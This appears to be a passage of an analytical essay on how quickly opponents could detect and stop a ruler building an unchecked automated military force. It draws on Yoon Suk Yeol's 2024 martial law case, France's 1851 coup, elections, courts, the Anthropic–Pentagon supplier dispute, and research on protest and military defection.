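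Lee, who succeeded Yoon as president, appointed Cho Eun-suk as special counsel. After a six-month investigation, Cho concluded in December 2025 that Yoon had been preparing for martial law since before October 2023. According to Newsday (2025), Cho said that Yoon and his associates had reshuffled the top of the military to put their own people in key posts, removed a defense minister who opposed the plan, and held dinner parties to win over military leaders. Yoon Min-sik (2025) reported in *South Korean ex-president Yoon Suk Yeol began preparations for martial law* that Cho thought the president's decision to move his office to the defense ministry's old premises had helped him conspire with the generals.

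In October 2024 the military flew drones into North Korea. Cho also accused Yoon of using the flights to provoke an attack that would justify martial law. The North did not retaliate, and Yoon declared martial law anyway.

The court that gave Yoon a life sentence ruled that he had decided on martial law only two days before declaring it, according to The Korea Times' *Special counsel finds signs of martial law preparations since early 2024*. Asia Business Daily's *'Insurrection Ringleader' Yoon Gets Life in First Trial* reported that the judges thought the measures "too crude" for a plan developed over a long time with firm intent. They also found too little specific evidence of such a plan.

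The crudeness of the operation is weak evidence against long planning, because people can botch a plan they have had for a year. But some of the special counsel's evidence for long planning is weak too. Cho's team quoted Yoon telling party leaders in November 2022 that he had emergency powers and would "sweep them all away", which an angry politician might say without planning anything.

Much of the dispute is about a notebook belonging to Noh Sang-won, a retired military intelligence commander who helped plan the operation. The judges in the insurrection trial did not accept it as evidence of preparation, but judges of the same district court did in June 2026, when they convicted Yoon's former justice minister, Park Sung-jae. They found that the preparations had begun in 2023, according to Seoul Shinmun's *‘노상원 수첩’ 인정한 법원* (2026).

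Admiral Kim Myung-soo, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a second special counsel, Kwon Chang-young, and his team that Yoon had asked him at a meeting on November 29, 2023, whether he would do anything he was told. The admiral replied that he would if the orders were just, and Yoon allegedly flew into a rage. Based on this account, the team dated the preparations for martial law to November 2023, according to the Miami Herald's *Ex-President Yoon made preparations for martial law since late 2023* (2026). The team said only that the question may have been an attempt to recruit the admiral.

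The strongest findings so far come from the trial over the drone flights, for which the district court sentenced Yoon to 30 years in June 2026. The flights were supposedly a response to the balloons full of trash that North Korea was sending south. But Financial News' *Yoon Sentenced to 30 Years in First Trial Over 'Pyongyang Drone' Allegations* (2026) reports that the judges noted the military flew the drones even when no balloons were coming. The judges concluded that Yoon had needed to create the conditions for martial law from September 2024, and they did so without the notebook, which they had excluded.

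On December 4, 2026, the Seoul High Court cut the sentence to 23 years because it read one of the charges, benefiting the enemy, more narrowly. It still found that Yoon had approved the flights to create conditions for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with Yoon first thinking of martial law on December 1. It fits better with him spending the autumn trying to create a pretext and making the final decision at the last moment. The two-day finding may therefore be right about when he decided but misleading about how long he prepared.

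The dispute is still before the courts. The High Court will rule on the insurrection case itself on January 26, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026). A separate appeal by the military commanders opened on December 3, 2026. Edaily's *"소설" vs "사전 준비"* (2026) reported that the prosecutors again argued that the preparations had taken months, while some of the commanders denied the charges.

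### How much warning each version allows

Some opposition lawmakers suspected in advance that Yoon might declare martial law. From July 2024 they challenged his choices for defense minister and key military commands, and GIGA reports that they publicly asked whether the appointments were a prelude to martial law. Yoon had been giving posts in the military, the police and the intelligence service to men from his old high school. There was also a precedent from 2017, when Park Geun-hye's defense minister ordered a martial law plan while the Constitutional Court was deciding whether to remove her as president. The plan became public only after she was removed.

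The table compares the different starting dates with the date of the declaration and with these first suspicions.

| Start of preparation | Who found this | Time before the declaration | Time before the first suspicions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2023 | First special counsel | More than 14 months | More than 9 months |
| November 2023 | Second special counsel | 12 months | 7 months |
| September 2024 | Court in the drone trial | About 3 months | None (suspicions came first) |
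| December 1, 2024 | Court in the insurrection trial | 2 days | None (suspicions came first) |

If the first special counsel is right, the preparation lasted about 14 months, and opponents saw nothing suspicious for the first nine. For the other five, they suspected something but had no proof until soldiers were on their way to the Assembly. The earlier formula therefore gives 14 − 9 − 5 = 0 months of usable time. Proof in August 2024 of what the dinners were for might have changed this, because the opposition already had the votes to pass laws and impeach ministers and would have had more than three months to use them.

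If the insurrection court is right, there was no plan for investigators to find before December 1, and the lawmakers who had worried in July were right about the danger but mistook a capability for an existing plan. Yoon had filled the commands with loyal officers, for whatever reason, and this may be why he could go from decision to declaration in two days.

A president who acts on impulse and has only checked weapons cannot build an unchecked force in two days. The rebuild delay would then work as its defenders hope, since the impulse might pass or the attempt might become public long before the new force was ready. But if an earlier government had already bought an unchecked force for the country's defense, the president could use it within two days, and the rebuild delay would not matter. Opponents who wait for evidence of a plot will therefore miss some of the danger, and they would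 do better to object to unchecked weapons whatever the ruler intends.

That is politically difficult because the weapons may have a legitimate use. The Korean judges faced a similar problem because declaring martial law is a lawful presidential power. According to Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026), the judges refused to treat an unlawful declaration as insurrection in itself, because doing so might deter a president from commanding the army in a real emergency. They convicted Yoon for sending troops to paralyze the Assembly. A court can wait for that kind of proof, but opponents of an automated force would not have it until the force attacked.

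South Korea's democracy survived without usable warning because its parliament could act in two and a half hours and the troops were slow. Machines would not have stalled out of reluctance, though they might still have arrived late if the planning was as poor as the judges thought. GIGA believes that a less amateurish attempt might have succeeded even with human soldiers. But lawmakers facing an unchecked automated force could not count on hesitation, so more of their protection would have to come from warning, which by every account the Koreans did not get in time.

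### France in 1851

Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte, a nephew of Napoleon I, won the French presidency in 1848 with 74 percent of the vote. The constitution barred presidents from serving two terms in a row, so he had to leave office in 1852, which gave him a publicly known motive for a coup from the start.

In January 1851 President Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte dismissed General Nicolas Changarnier, who commanded both the regular troops in Paris and the city's National Guard and sided with the Assembly's conservative majority. Adolphe Thiers, a leader of that majority, warned the Assembly that if it gave way, "the Empire is made". The Assembly passed a vote of no confidence in the ministers, and Bonaparte replaced them, but Changarnier did not get his command back.

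Louis-Napoleon then tried to stay in office legally by having the constitution revised. On July 19 the Assembly voted 446 to 278 in favor, but revision needed three quarters of the votes, or 543 of the 724 cast.

In August a small group began secretly planning the coup. It included the president's half-brother, Charles de Morny, and General Jacques Leroy de Saint-Arnaud. The next steps were public again. On October 26 Saint-Arnaud became war minister, and a circular soon reminded soldiers of their duty of "passive obedience". Other loyalists took charge of the Paris garrison and the Paris police.

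The Assembly's quaestors, the members responsible for its buildings and security, saw the danger. A decree of 1848 had allowed the Assembly's president to call out troops without asking the war minister. In early November the quaestors proposed writing this power into an explicit law and posting it in the barracks, so that any officer who received such a summons would know he had to obey. On November 17 the Assembly rejected the proposal by roughly 400 votes to 300.

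The president's supporters voted against it, and so did most of the republican left, whose votes decided the matter. Many on the left feared the president less than the royalists who led the conservative majority and might use the troops to bring back a king. That majority had also taken the vote away from about three million men in 1850, and Louis-Napoleon had just asked the Assembly to give it back. Michel de Bourges, a speaker for the left, told the Assembly that the people were already its invisible sentinel.

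Fifteen days later, on December 2, troops occupied central Paris, and police arrested Thiers, Changarnier and other leaders. About 220 members of the Assembly met in a local town hall and voted to depose the president, but most of them were soon arrested. The army put down the resistance in Paris within three days and the provincial risings soon after, and Louis-Napoleon became emperor a year later.

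Opponents had nearly 11 months of warning counting from Changarnier's dismissal, or five weeks counting from Saint-Arnaud's appointment. The ruler had almost no head start on them except in the planning itself. About 300 members thought the danger serious enough to vote for troops of their own, but the recognition lag could end only when a majority agreed with them, and no majority did before the coup.

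More evidence might not have produced a majority for the proposal. Members on the left had seen the same appointments as everyone else. The proposal would have protected them from the president but put soldiers under the control of people they trusted even less. Opponents of an automated force could likewise all see that the ruler's drones lack an authorization check and still disagree about who should be able to stop or command the drones.

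The quaestors wanted the Assembly to be able to order troops into action, which is more than a power to refuse. Someone would need the same power over checked weapons to use them against an unchecked force. The French vote suggests that legislators may not agree to such a power during a crisis, when each party is thinking about which of its rivals would hold it.

The Assembly's members had some excuse. Rumors of a coup had gone around Paris for much of the year, and each one that came to nothing made the next less believable. In June, Changarnier had assured the Assembly that soldiers would not march against it and that its members could deliberate in peace.

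### Whether preparation can stay hidden

People who think opponents would notice a new force usually reason that it needs money, sites, tests and staff. Auditors can find the money, satellites can photograph the sites, neighbors can hear the tests, and the staff may talk.

A simple model shows how much the number of people could matter. Suppose each of *n* people who know about a project has a chance *p* of revealing it in any month, independently of the others. The chance that it stays secret for *t* months is then

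(1 − *p*)^(*nt*),

and the average time until somebody talks is about 1/(*np*) months. If *p* is one in a thousand, a project with 1,000 people stays secret for about a month on average, and its chance of lasting a year is less than one in 100,000. A project with 30 people has a 70 percent chance of lasting a year. If AI also halves the length of the project to six months, the chance rises to 84 percent.

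So if AI lets a ruler replace most of the engineers and factory workers, opponents could lose much of their warning. But the model's numbers are invented, and the South Korean case suggests that it overstates how much warning people give even before AI replaces them.

If the special counsels are right, a fair number of senior people had some reason to worry before December 2024, including a defense minister who lost his post and generals who went to the dinners. Admiral Kim told investigators about his 2023 conversation with Yoon only in May 2026, when Yoon was already serving a life sentence. According to Financial News, the admiral and others had also kept opposing the drone flights, but the defense minister ordered them anyway. Their objections stayed inside the military, so the opposition got no warning. Removing such witnesses would hurt opponents less than the model implies, because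 the witnesses had not been speaking to them.

People can also take part without knowing what they are part of. Six hours before the declaration, two brigadier generals met a retired intelligence commander at a burger restaurant south of Seoul. Prosecutors said he gave them instructions for investigating election fraud under martial law. In October 2026 a court acquitted both generals, and the judges thought the two had apparently not known of specific plans, according to The Korea Herald's *Court acquits ex-generals accused of planning martial law at burger joint* (2026). The same court acquitted six other former military officials charged over sending troops to the Assembly and elsewhere. The verdicts show only what prosecutors could not prove, and some of the men may have guessed more than they admitted.

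An appeals court ruled in April 2026 that Yoon had called in only a few ministers to simulate a cabinet meeting before the declaration, according to Michigan Public (2026). Seven other ministers received no notice.

But Yoon's case applies only partly to an automated force. He could leave people uninformed because the army already existed and most of its members only had to follow orders for one night. A ruler building a new force needs people to do unusual work for months, and someone who removes an approval step from a weapon's software is likely to notice what the step was for. Such a project would probably be harder to hide than Yoon's, at least while people still do that work.

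Losing the warning that comes from changes in military command seems more serious. In both France and South Korea, these changes caused the early public alarm. Thiers gave his warning when Changarnier lost his post, and the Korean opposition became suspicious over the appointments of a defense minister and a few commanders. Both presidents had to make such changes because they needed officers who would obey. A ruler with an unchecked automated force would need far fewer such officers and could leave the generals in place. The ruler would still want trusted people in charge of procurement, software and maintenance, but few journalists follow those posts.

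Legislators could decide to follow these purchases, since there are few of them, but they would also need the power to examine what is being bought. South Korea's National Assembly lacks the authority to review major procurement decisions independently, according to GIGA, and many members of its defense committee are former officers with close ties to the armed forces.

AI does less to hide the physical work, since thousands of drones still need parts, storage and somewhere to fly. A ruler would therefore struggle to keep the whole project secret, and would have less need to if a foreign enemy could be used to justify it. Opponents are more likely to see the drones and disagree about them, as the French Assembly disagreed about its president, than to see nothing. The programmers who know whether the software still contains the approval step could settle the disagreement, but programming is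 probably the part of the work in which AI can replace the most people.

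## How long elections, courts and legislatures take

Opponents who agree that a ruler is building an unchecked force still need a remedy they can complete before the force is in service. In the earlier example, they have eight months of the 18-month build in which to act. Elections, impeachments and lawsuits can lawfully remove or restrain a ruler, but some take days and others years.

### Elections

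The fixed date of an election usually has nothing to do with when the ruler begins to build. If a country votes every *C* months and the ruler starts at a random point in the cycle, the chance that a vote falls within the usable time *U* is

P = U / C,

as long as *U* is no longer than *C*. With a national vote every 48 months and eight usable months, the chance is 8/48, or about 17 percent. With a vote every 24 months, it is 33 percent. If AI halves the build and leaves only two usable months, as in the earlier example, the chances drop to about 4 and 8 percent.

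These figures are somewhat too high, because a ruler who loses an election doesn't leave that day. An American president stays in office for about 11 weeks after the vote, commands the armed forces throughout, and could use the time to finish a force. If the handover takes two months, the vote has to fall in the first six of the eight usable months, and the chance of that in a four-year cycle is 6/48, or 12.5 percent. If votes are held every two years, some may choose only a legislature, as American midterm elections do. The new majority would then have to impeach the president in the time left.

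The ruler can also choose when to start. A ruler who starts just after a vote and finishes in less than a full election cycle will face no election during the build. An 18-month build that starts the week after a vote ends 30 months before the next one in a four-year cycle, and six months before it in a two-year cycle. Opponents can be sure of a vote in time only if their usable time is at least as long as the cycle.

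Elections have nevertheless removed leaders who were weakening democracy. Nord and Lindberg (2025), writing for the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research center that measures democracy worldwide, give Brazil and Poland as examples. Jair Bolsonaro became president of Brazil in January 2019, lost the October 2022 election and left office after four years. Poland's Law and Justice party governed from November 2015 to December 2023. It won one election during those eight years before losing its majority in October 2023. Bolsonaro's term was long enough for two consecutive 18-month builds, and Law and Justice's time in power was long enough for five.

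Bolsonaro's case also shows that a ruler may not accept an election result. In 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court convicted him of plotting a coup to stay in power after his defeat. The commanders of the army and the air force testified that they had refused to take part. A ruler whose unchecked force was ready by then would not have needed their cooperation, so both the vote and the handover have to fall within the usable time.

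Elections are slow, but they may still be safer than the alternatives. Nord and Lindberg write that attempts to remove such a leader by irregular means are the most likely to end in the breakdown of democracy.

### Legislatures

A legislature can act whenever it has the votes, and in a parliamentary system it can act very quickly. Spain's opposition filed a motion of no confidence against Prime Minister Mariano Rajoy on May 25, 2018, and his successor took office eight days later.

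Removing a president usually takes longer. South Korea took 111 days to remove Yoon after impeaching him. Brazil took about nine months to remove Dilma Rousseff, from December 2015, when the speaker of the lower house accepted a request for her impeachment, to August 2016. Eight usable months would be enough for the Korean procedure but slightly too short for the Brazilian one.

But both presidents lost their powers before the final verdict, Yoon on the day the Assembly impeached him and Rousseff after a little over five months. For opponents trying to stop the force from being built, an early suspension is more useful than a quick trial. An American president keeps every power of the office until the Senate convicts.

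Legislatures often find it harder to gather the votes to remove a leader than to complete the procedure in time. The House of Representatives impeached Donald Trump on January 13, 2021, a week after his supporters attacked the Capitol, and the Senate finished its trial a month later. It voted 57 to 43 to convict, ten votes short of the required two thirds, partly because some senators thought they could not try a president who had already left office. A five-week procedure would fit easily into eight months, but it would succeed only if two thirds of the senators were willing to convict.

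Nord and Lindberg, citing earlier research, conclude that legislatures can do very little to halt a democratic decline once it has started. This is probably because many leaders who dismantle democratic institutions were elected along with a friendly majority. Yoon had no such majority, so South Korea is a poor guide to what most legislatures would do.

A conviction ends a president's legal authority, so soldiers and officials who had been following orders out of duty have a reason to stop. Machines that take orders from one person would keep following them until somebody cut off that person's access.

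### Courts

One person can file a lawsuit, but a judge may refuse to hear it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court rejected a suit by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who feared the government was intercepting their communications. The Court ruled that they had not shown the harm was "certainly impending". Citizens who sued over a drone fleet that had not yet attacked anyone would face the same objection. A supplier that had lost a contract for insisting on the authorization check could show a loss more easily.

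Courts can issue temporary orders within days or weeks, but final judgments take months, and appeals can add years. The ruler is legally bound to obey at each stage, but judges have no force of their own. In the United States, the marshals who enforce federal court orders belong to the Justice Department, which answers to the president. Nord and Lindberg find that a strong judiciary makes the breakdown of democracy less likely, but their evidence comes from governments whose officials could decide to respect a ruling, which a fully automated force could not do.

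### The order in which institutions weaken

A ruler can use the rebuild delay to weaken the courts, the legislature and the electoral system, so it matters which fails first. *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2022) looks for a typical order during autocratization, a substantial decline in a country's democratic institutions. It covers all 69 completed episodes that began in democracies between 1900 and 2021, and tracks 31 V-Dem indicators: seven on checks by courts and legislatures, 13 on the media and civil society, and 11 on elections and parties.

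They put all the indicators on comparable scales and compared them in pairs. If one was higher than the other in more than half of the cases they observed, they inferred that it declined later. They therefore counted an indicator that was higher than most of the others among the last to decline.

On average, courts and legislatures weakened first, the media and civil society next, and elections last. The right to vote was among the last to weaken. The order was much the same whether or not democracy survived. However, only seven of the 69 episodes ended with democracy intact, so this comparison rests on few cases.

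Some countries differ from the average. In countries with long democratic experience, the media and civil society tended to weaken earlier, and courts and legislatures later. Nord and Lindberg, who describe mostly recent cases, also write that leaders typically attack the media and civil society first. The evidence that elections weaken last is more consistent, but it applies more to whether a vote is held than to whether it is fair. Where democracy broke down, the election authority tended to lose its independence relatively early. Since 1994, voting irregularities have also appeared earlier in the process than before.

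An election scheduled late in the delay will probably take place, but by then the ruler may control the people who count the votes. Courts and legislatures are strongest at the start of the delay, when opponents have the least evidence to bring to them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that when the build starts a court has an 80 percent chance of ruling against the ruler and being obeyed, and that this chance falls by three percentage points a month as the ruler replaces judges. If a ruling takes six months, a plaintiff who sues at the first visible sign, in month six, has a 44 percent chance of success. One who waits until month ten, when most opponents agree that the build is under way, has a 32 percent chance. Whenever courts are losing their independence, each month opponents take to recognize the build leaves them less time to act and makes a lawsuit less likely to succeed.

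The study can't show how fast this happens, because its method deliberately ignores elapsed time and treats several years without change as a single observation. In a healthy democracy, the courts might still be independent at the end of an 18-month build, but a patient ruler could avoid this problem by weakening them first.

An automated force might also change when a ruler moves against the courts. Past rulers had reason to capture the courts early, because soldiers and officials were more willing to follow orders that judges had approved. A ruler who expects the force to replace those people has less reason to do this, and might leave the courts alone until the force is ready and then ignore their rulings. Opponents who relied on attacks on the courts as a warning would then get none before the force was ready.

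### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon replaced the AI company Anthropic as a supplier while Anthropic fought it in court. The dispute arose because Anthropic would not let the military use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The recorded dates of the replacement and the lawsuits show which moved faster.

A supplier's contract terms are only an analogy for an authorization check. An authorization check is supposed to stop the weapon from firing, while the restrictions were promises that the Pentagon's contractors had made. Anthropic could not technically enforce them or see how the Pentagon used the model, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Claude is also a general-purpose language model rather than a weapon, and the Pentagon said it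 wanted the model only for lawful uses.

American defense and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. The company gave up most of them but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". He warned that if it didn't, he might blacklist the company or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly on February 26.

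The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon.

The table sets the replacement beside the litigation.

| Date in 2026 | Days since the ban | Replacement | Litigation |
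|---|---|---|---|
| February 27 | 0 | Ban, with six months to phase out Claude; OpenAI announces its deal | |
| March 9 | 10 | | Anthropic sues in two courts |
| March 26 | 27 | | California judge temporarily blocks the ban |
| April 8 | 40 | | Washington appeals court refuses to suspend a second designation |
| June 8 | 101 | Pentagon reported to be testing other companies' models | |
| August 26 | 180 | 90 percent of Anthropic's products reported removed | |
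| August 27 | 181 | | California judge rules for Anthropic |
| September 25 | 210 | | Appeals court rules for the Pentagon |
| October 5 | 220 | Pentagon reported to have stopped using Claude | |
| October 13 | 228 | | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) lists models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as the candidates to replace Claude on classified systems. The 90 percent figure comes from BFM.ru's *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября*. In September, Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) described a fast-tracked migration of the rest.

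Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report, said that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. The Pentagon had been using the model to analyze intelligence data through a system called Maven, and had to move that work to other models. According to Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026), it finished more than a month late, and nobody explained why. The replacement therefore took a little over seven months.

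### What each side argued

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws against it. One, from 2010, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a military system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines the risk more broadly and sends challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington.

The Pentagon's case came largely from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary. He argued that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad, which made Michael doubt that the software would keep working. The Pentagon also insisted that the law, not a company's terms of service, should limit what the military does.

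The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in the Washington case, made this argument in democratic terms. It argued that a company may decline the military's business but cannot become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

Anthropic replied that the government was punishing it for its public views on AI safety, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. It denied that it could sabotage anything, saying that it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it and that the Pentagon tested each new version before using it.

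The California judge, Rita Lin, agreed on nearly every point. She found that the government had retaliated against a critic, and noted that the government's conduct did not suggest it feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he called it a danger. On March 4, the day after the formal designation was signed, Michael told Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

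The appeals court in Washington was more receptive to the Pentagon from the start. In April it refused to suspend the second designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But it agreed to hear the case quickly.

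The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on September 25, as detailed in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority held that the 2018 law covers anyone who can manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. It accepted that Anthropic had no remote off-switch, but noted that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon can't use old versions forever. It also thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its opinions.

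Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering deception and sabotage, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). As of November 20, the full court had not decided whether to take the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

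Even a win there would come late. On August 15, 2025, a panel of the same court ruled for the government in a case about the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (Troutman Pepper Locke, *D.C. Circuit Grants Rehearing En Banc in NTEU v. CFPB*). The full court agreed to rehear the case and set the argument for February 24, 2026 (Orrick, 2025). At that pace, the court would hear Anthropic's argument in April 2027, six months after the Pentagon stopped using Claude.

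### Why winning in court did not stop the replacement

Anthropic won a favorable order 27 days after the ban, far sooner than the Pentagon could replace Claude. The order made little difference to the replacement, partly because the second designation stayed in force. Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist a week after the August ruling.

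The more important reason is that no law required the Pentagon to keep using Claude. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier, and her final order preserved that freedom, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Anthropic did not ask for more, and had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company. Opponents of an unchecked force could likewise win a quick ruling that the ruler had mistreated a supplier, but the replacement would still go ahead. To stop it, they would need a law that requires the authorization check and a court willing to enforce that law.

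Anthropic also had advantages that opponents of a secret build would lack. The refusal and the ban were public, so there was no head start and almost no recognition lag. The company could show large financial losses and reached court in only ten days. If litigation could not stop the replacement with these advantages, it would probably do worse against a ruler who worked in secret, unless the law in that case were much stronger.

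The Pentagon gave up little while it waited, because it could keep using Claude during the phase-out. Trump threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not cooperate. Hegseth had told the company that he had many other suppliers. Buying from several suppliers, as Forethought recommends, can therefore make it easier for a government to drop one that objects.

Seven months is some evidence of how long a large military takes to replace software, and few such figures are public. It is hard to apply to weapons, whose software could take longer to replace, because the replacements for Claude already existed, or less time, because Claude was in use in many systems and a ruler might need to change the software of only one kind of drone. If a ruler could instead compel the original supplier to remove a restriction, as Hegseth threatened to do, there might be almost no delay.

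The appeals court's reasoning could make an authorization check harder to defend. A manufacturer that builds weapons that do not carry out unapproved orders has, in a sense, designed them so that someone can deny their function. A government that disliked the check might therefore call the manufacturer a supply-chain risk, although no court has ruled on such a case.

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that, at a meeting in December 2025, the company had said the Pentagon would have to call it for permission to make an exception to its restrictions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage terms. But a phone call for permission is the closest thing in the dispute to an authorization check, and the Pentagon treated it as a reason to exclude Anthropic.

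AFPI's objection to a private veto has some force when a company's executives give the permission, because nobody elected them. It is much weaker when the law assigns that job to judges, legislators or military officers.

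## How fast defections, mass protest and foreign pressure work

A ruler can ignore a court or a legislature for as long as soldiers, police and officials keep obeying. If enough of them stop, the ruler can be out of office within days. Mass protest and some foreign pressure work largely by persuading them to stop. Defections, protest and foreign pressure can work much faster than an impeachment or an appeal, but they are also the remedies that an unchecked automated force would weaken most, because it replaces the people who might refuse to obey.

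### How protest removes a ruler

Protesters rarely have the means to remove a ruler, but they can make the ruler's position harder to defend. Strikes reduce government revenue, and to clear the streets the ruler has to send police or soldiers and perhaps order them to shoot. Some of the police and soldiers have relatives in the crowd, and others worry that the ruler might fall and a new government might put them on trial. As the protest grows, the ruler has to ask more of them, until enough of them refuse or the ruler's allies decide that a resignation would be safer.

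In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), the political scientists Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth call it "backfire" when violence against unarmed people hurts the government responsible, by bringing out more protesters and dividing its supporters. Staying peaceful under attack seems to help protesters. In their data, among campaigns that a government met with violence, nonviolent ones were more than six times as likely as violent ones to succeed. But among nonviolent campaigns alone, the government's violence made no measurable difference to the outcome, which suggests that opponents shouldn't count on backfire.

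Campaigns that faced a violent crackdown were more than four times as likely to succeed when security forces defected on a large scale. Part of this difference may arise because soldiers are more willing to abandon a government that is already losing.

Soldiers can defect without joining the protesters. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) found that nonviolent campaigns make members of the security forces more likely to shirk, openly criticize the government or withdraw their support, while desertion and switching sides are more likely in violent campaigns. Shirking can be enough to defeat a ruler who depends on soldiers, and the hesitation of Yoon's troops helped defeat him. To stop an automated force, some soldiers would have to disable the machines or join the opposition with their weapons and fight, and peaceful protest is less likely to make them do that.

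### Why defections can come within hours

Soldiers who have obeyed a ruler for decades can abandon that ruler in an afternoon. Singh's *Seizing Power* explains how, using data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). According to a review by Orbach (2017), *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said they had chosen the likely winner for their own sake and their soldiers', whatever their political beliefs.

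A simple model makes the suddenness easier to understand. Suppose an officer who defects gains *b* if the ruler falls and loses *c* if the ruler survives. If the officer puts the chance that the ruler will fall at *q*, defecting is worthwhile when

*qb* > (1 − *q*)*c*, or *q* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

If the punishment for failure is four times as bad as the reward for success is good, an officer will defect only if *q*, the chance of success, is above 80 percent. An officer who detests the ruler but puts the chance at 60 percent stays loyal. The chance depends mostly on what other officers do, and they are all making the same calculation about each other. A broadcast, or one regiment's refusal, can raise many officers' estimates from 60 percent to 85 percent on the same evening without changing anyone's opinion of the ruler.

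Singh argues that the coup plotters in Moscow in August 1991 had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's side. Yeltsin's people convinced the army and the public that soldiers were defecting in great numbers. The plotters began to doubt that their troops would obey and called off their attack on the parliament, and the coup failed within three days.

In Germany in July 1944, many officers took the plot against Hitler seriously in the early afternoon, when nobody knew whether he was alive. By late afternoon the radio had announced that he was alive, and even supporters were deserting the plot. In Spain in 1981, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform about seven hours after armed men had seized the parliament. In an interview for On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh credits that one broadcast with defeating the coup.

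Protesters make a similar calculation. In a Belfer Center interview, Chenoweth described someone in a very repressive country who hears a rumor of an uprising and looks out the window. If the street is empty, most people stay home.

Orbach thinks Singh goes too far in dismissing the role of beliefs and civilians. Seven of the eight coups or attempts that Singh studied closely took place in Ghana, and officers elsewhere may behave differently. In Tokyo in 1936, some undecided officers considered joining a rebellion until the emperor, whom the rebels regarded as divine, ordered the army to put it down. In Turkey in 2016, plotters seized a television station and announced they had won, as Singh would have advised, but crowds surrounded their tanks and the coup failed.

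Even with these corrections, a ruler's opponents would gain a lot from a public event that every officer knows the other officers have heard about too. Singh told On the Media that Twitter spreads information well but privately, which is less useful. A televised impeachment vote, or a supreme court judgment that everyone hears about on the same day, might start defections even if the ruler ignored it.

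Without such an event, a slow build-up doesn't make anyone choose, and officers can put off the decision for months.

### How often campaigns succeed, and how long they take

Stephan and Chenoweth compiled data on 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to change a government, drive out an occupier or secede. They counted a campaign as a success if it had a visible effect and reached its stated goal within two years of ending. By that standard, 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns and 26 percent of the violent ones succeeded. They acknowledge that the data cannot include movements that a government crushed before anyone noticed them. The true success rate is therefore probably lower, and a ruler with good surveillance would presumably crush more movements that early.

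Chenoweth has put the average length of a nonviolent campaign at about three years. Violent uprisings last about two and a half times as long, according to *Standing Idly by during the Revolution* (Gates, Dahl and Nygård, 2016). Many nonviolent campaigns finish much sooner than the average, which matters for opponents with only eight usable months. Ilker Kalin and colleagues studied 381 campaigns between 1945 and 2013. Of the nonviolent ones, 30 percent achieved their goals within a year of launch and 51 percent within three years, according to Stockholm University's *Nonviolent Movements Not Only Win — They Win Faster* (2026).

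If the chance of success is the same in every month of the first year, a 30 percent chance over 12 months implies about 21 percent over eight months and 6 percent over two. These figures are close to the chances that an election held every four years falls within the same periods, which are 17 and 4 percent. But opponents can choose when to start a protest, and they can prepare for an election at the same time.

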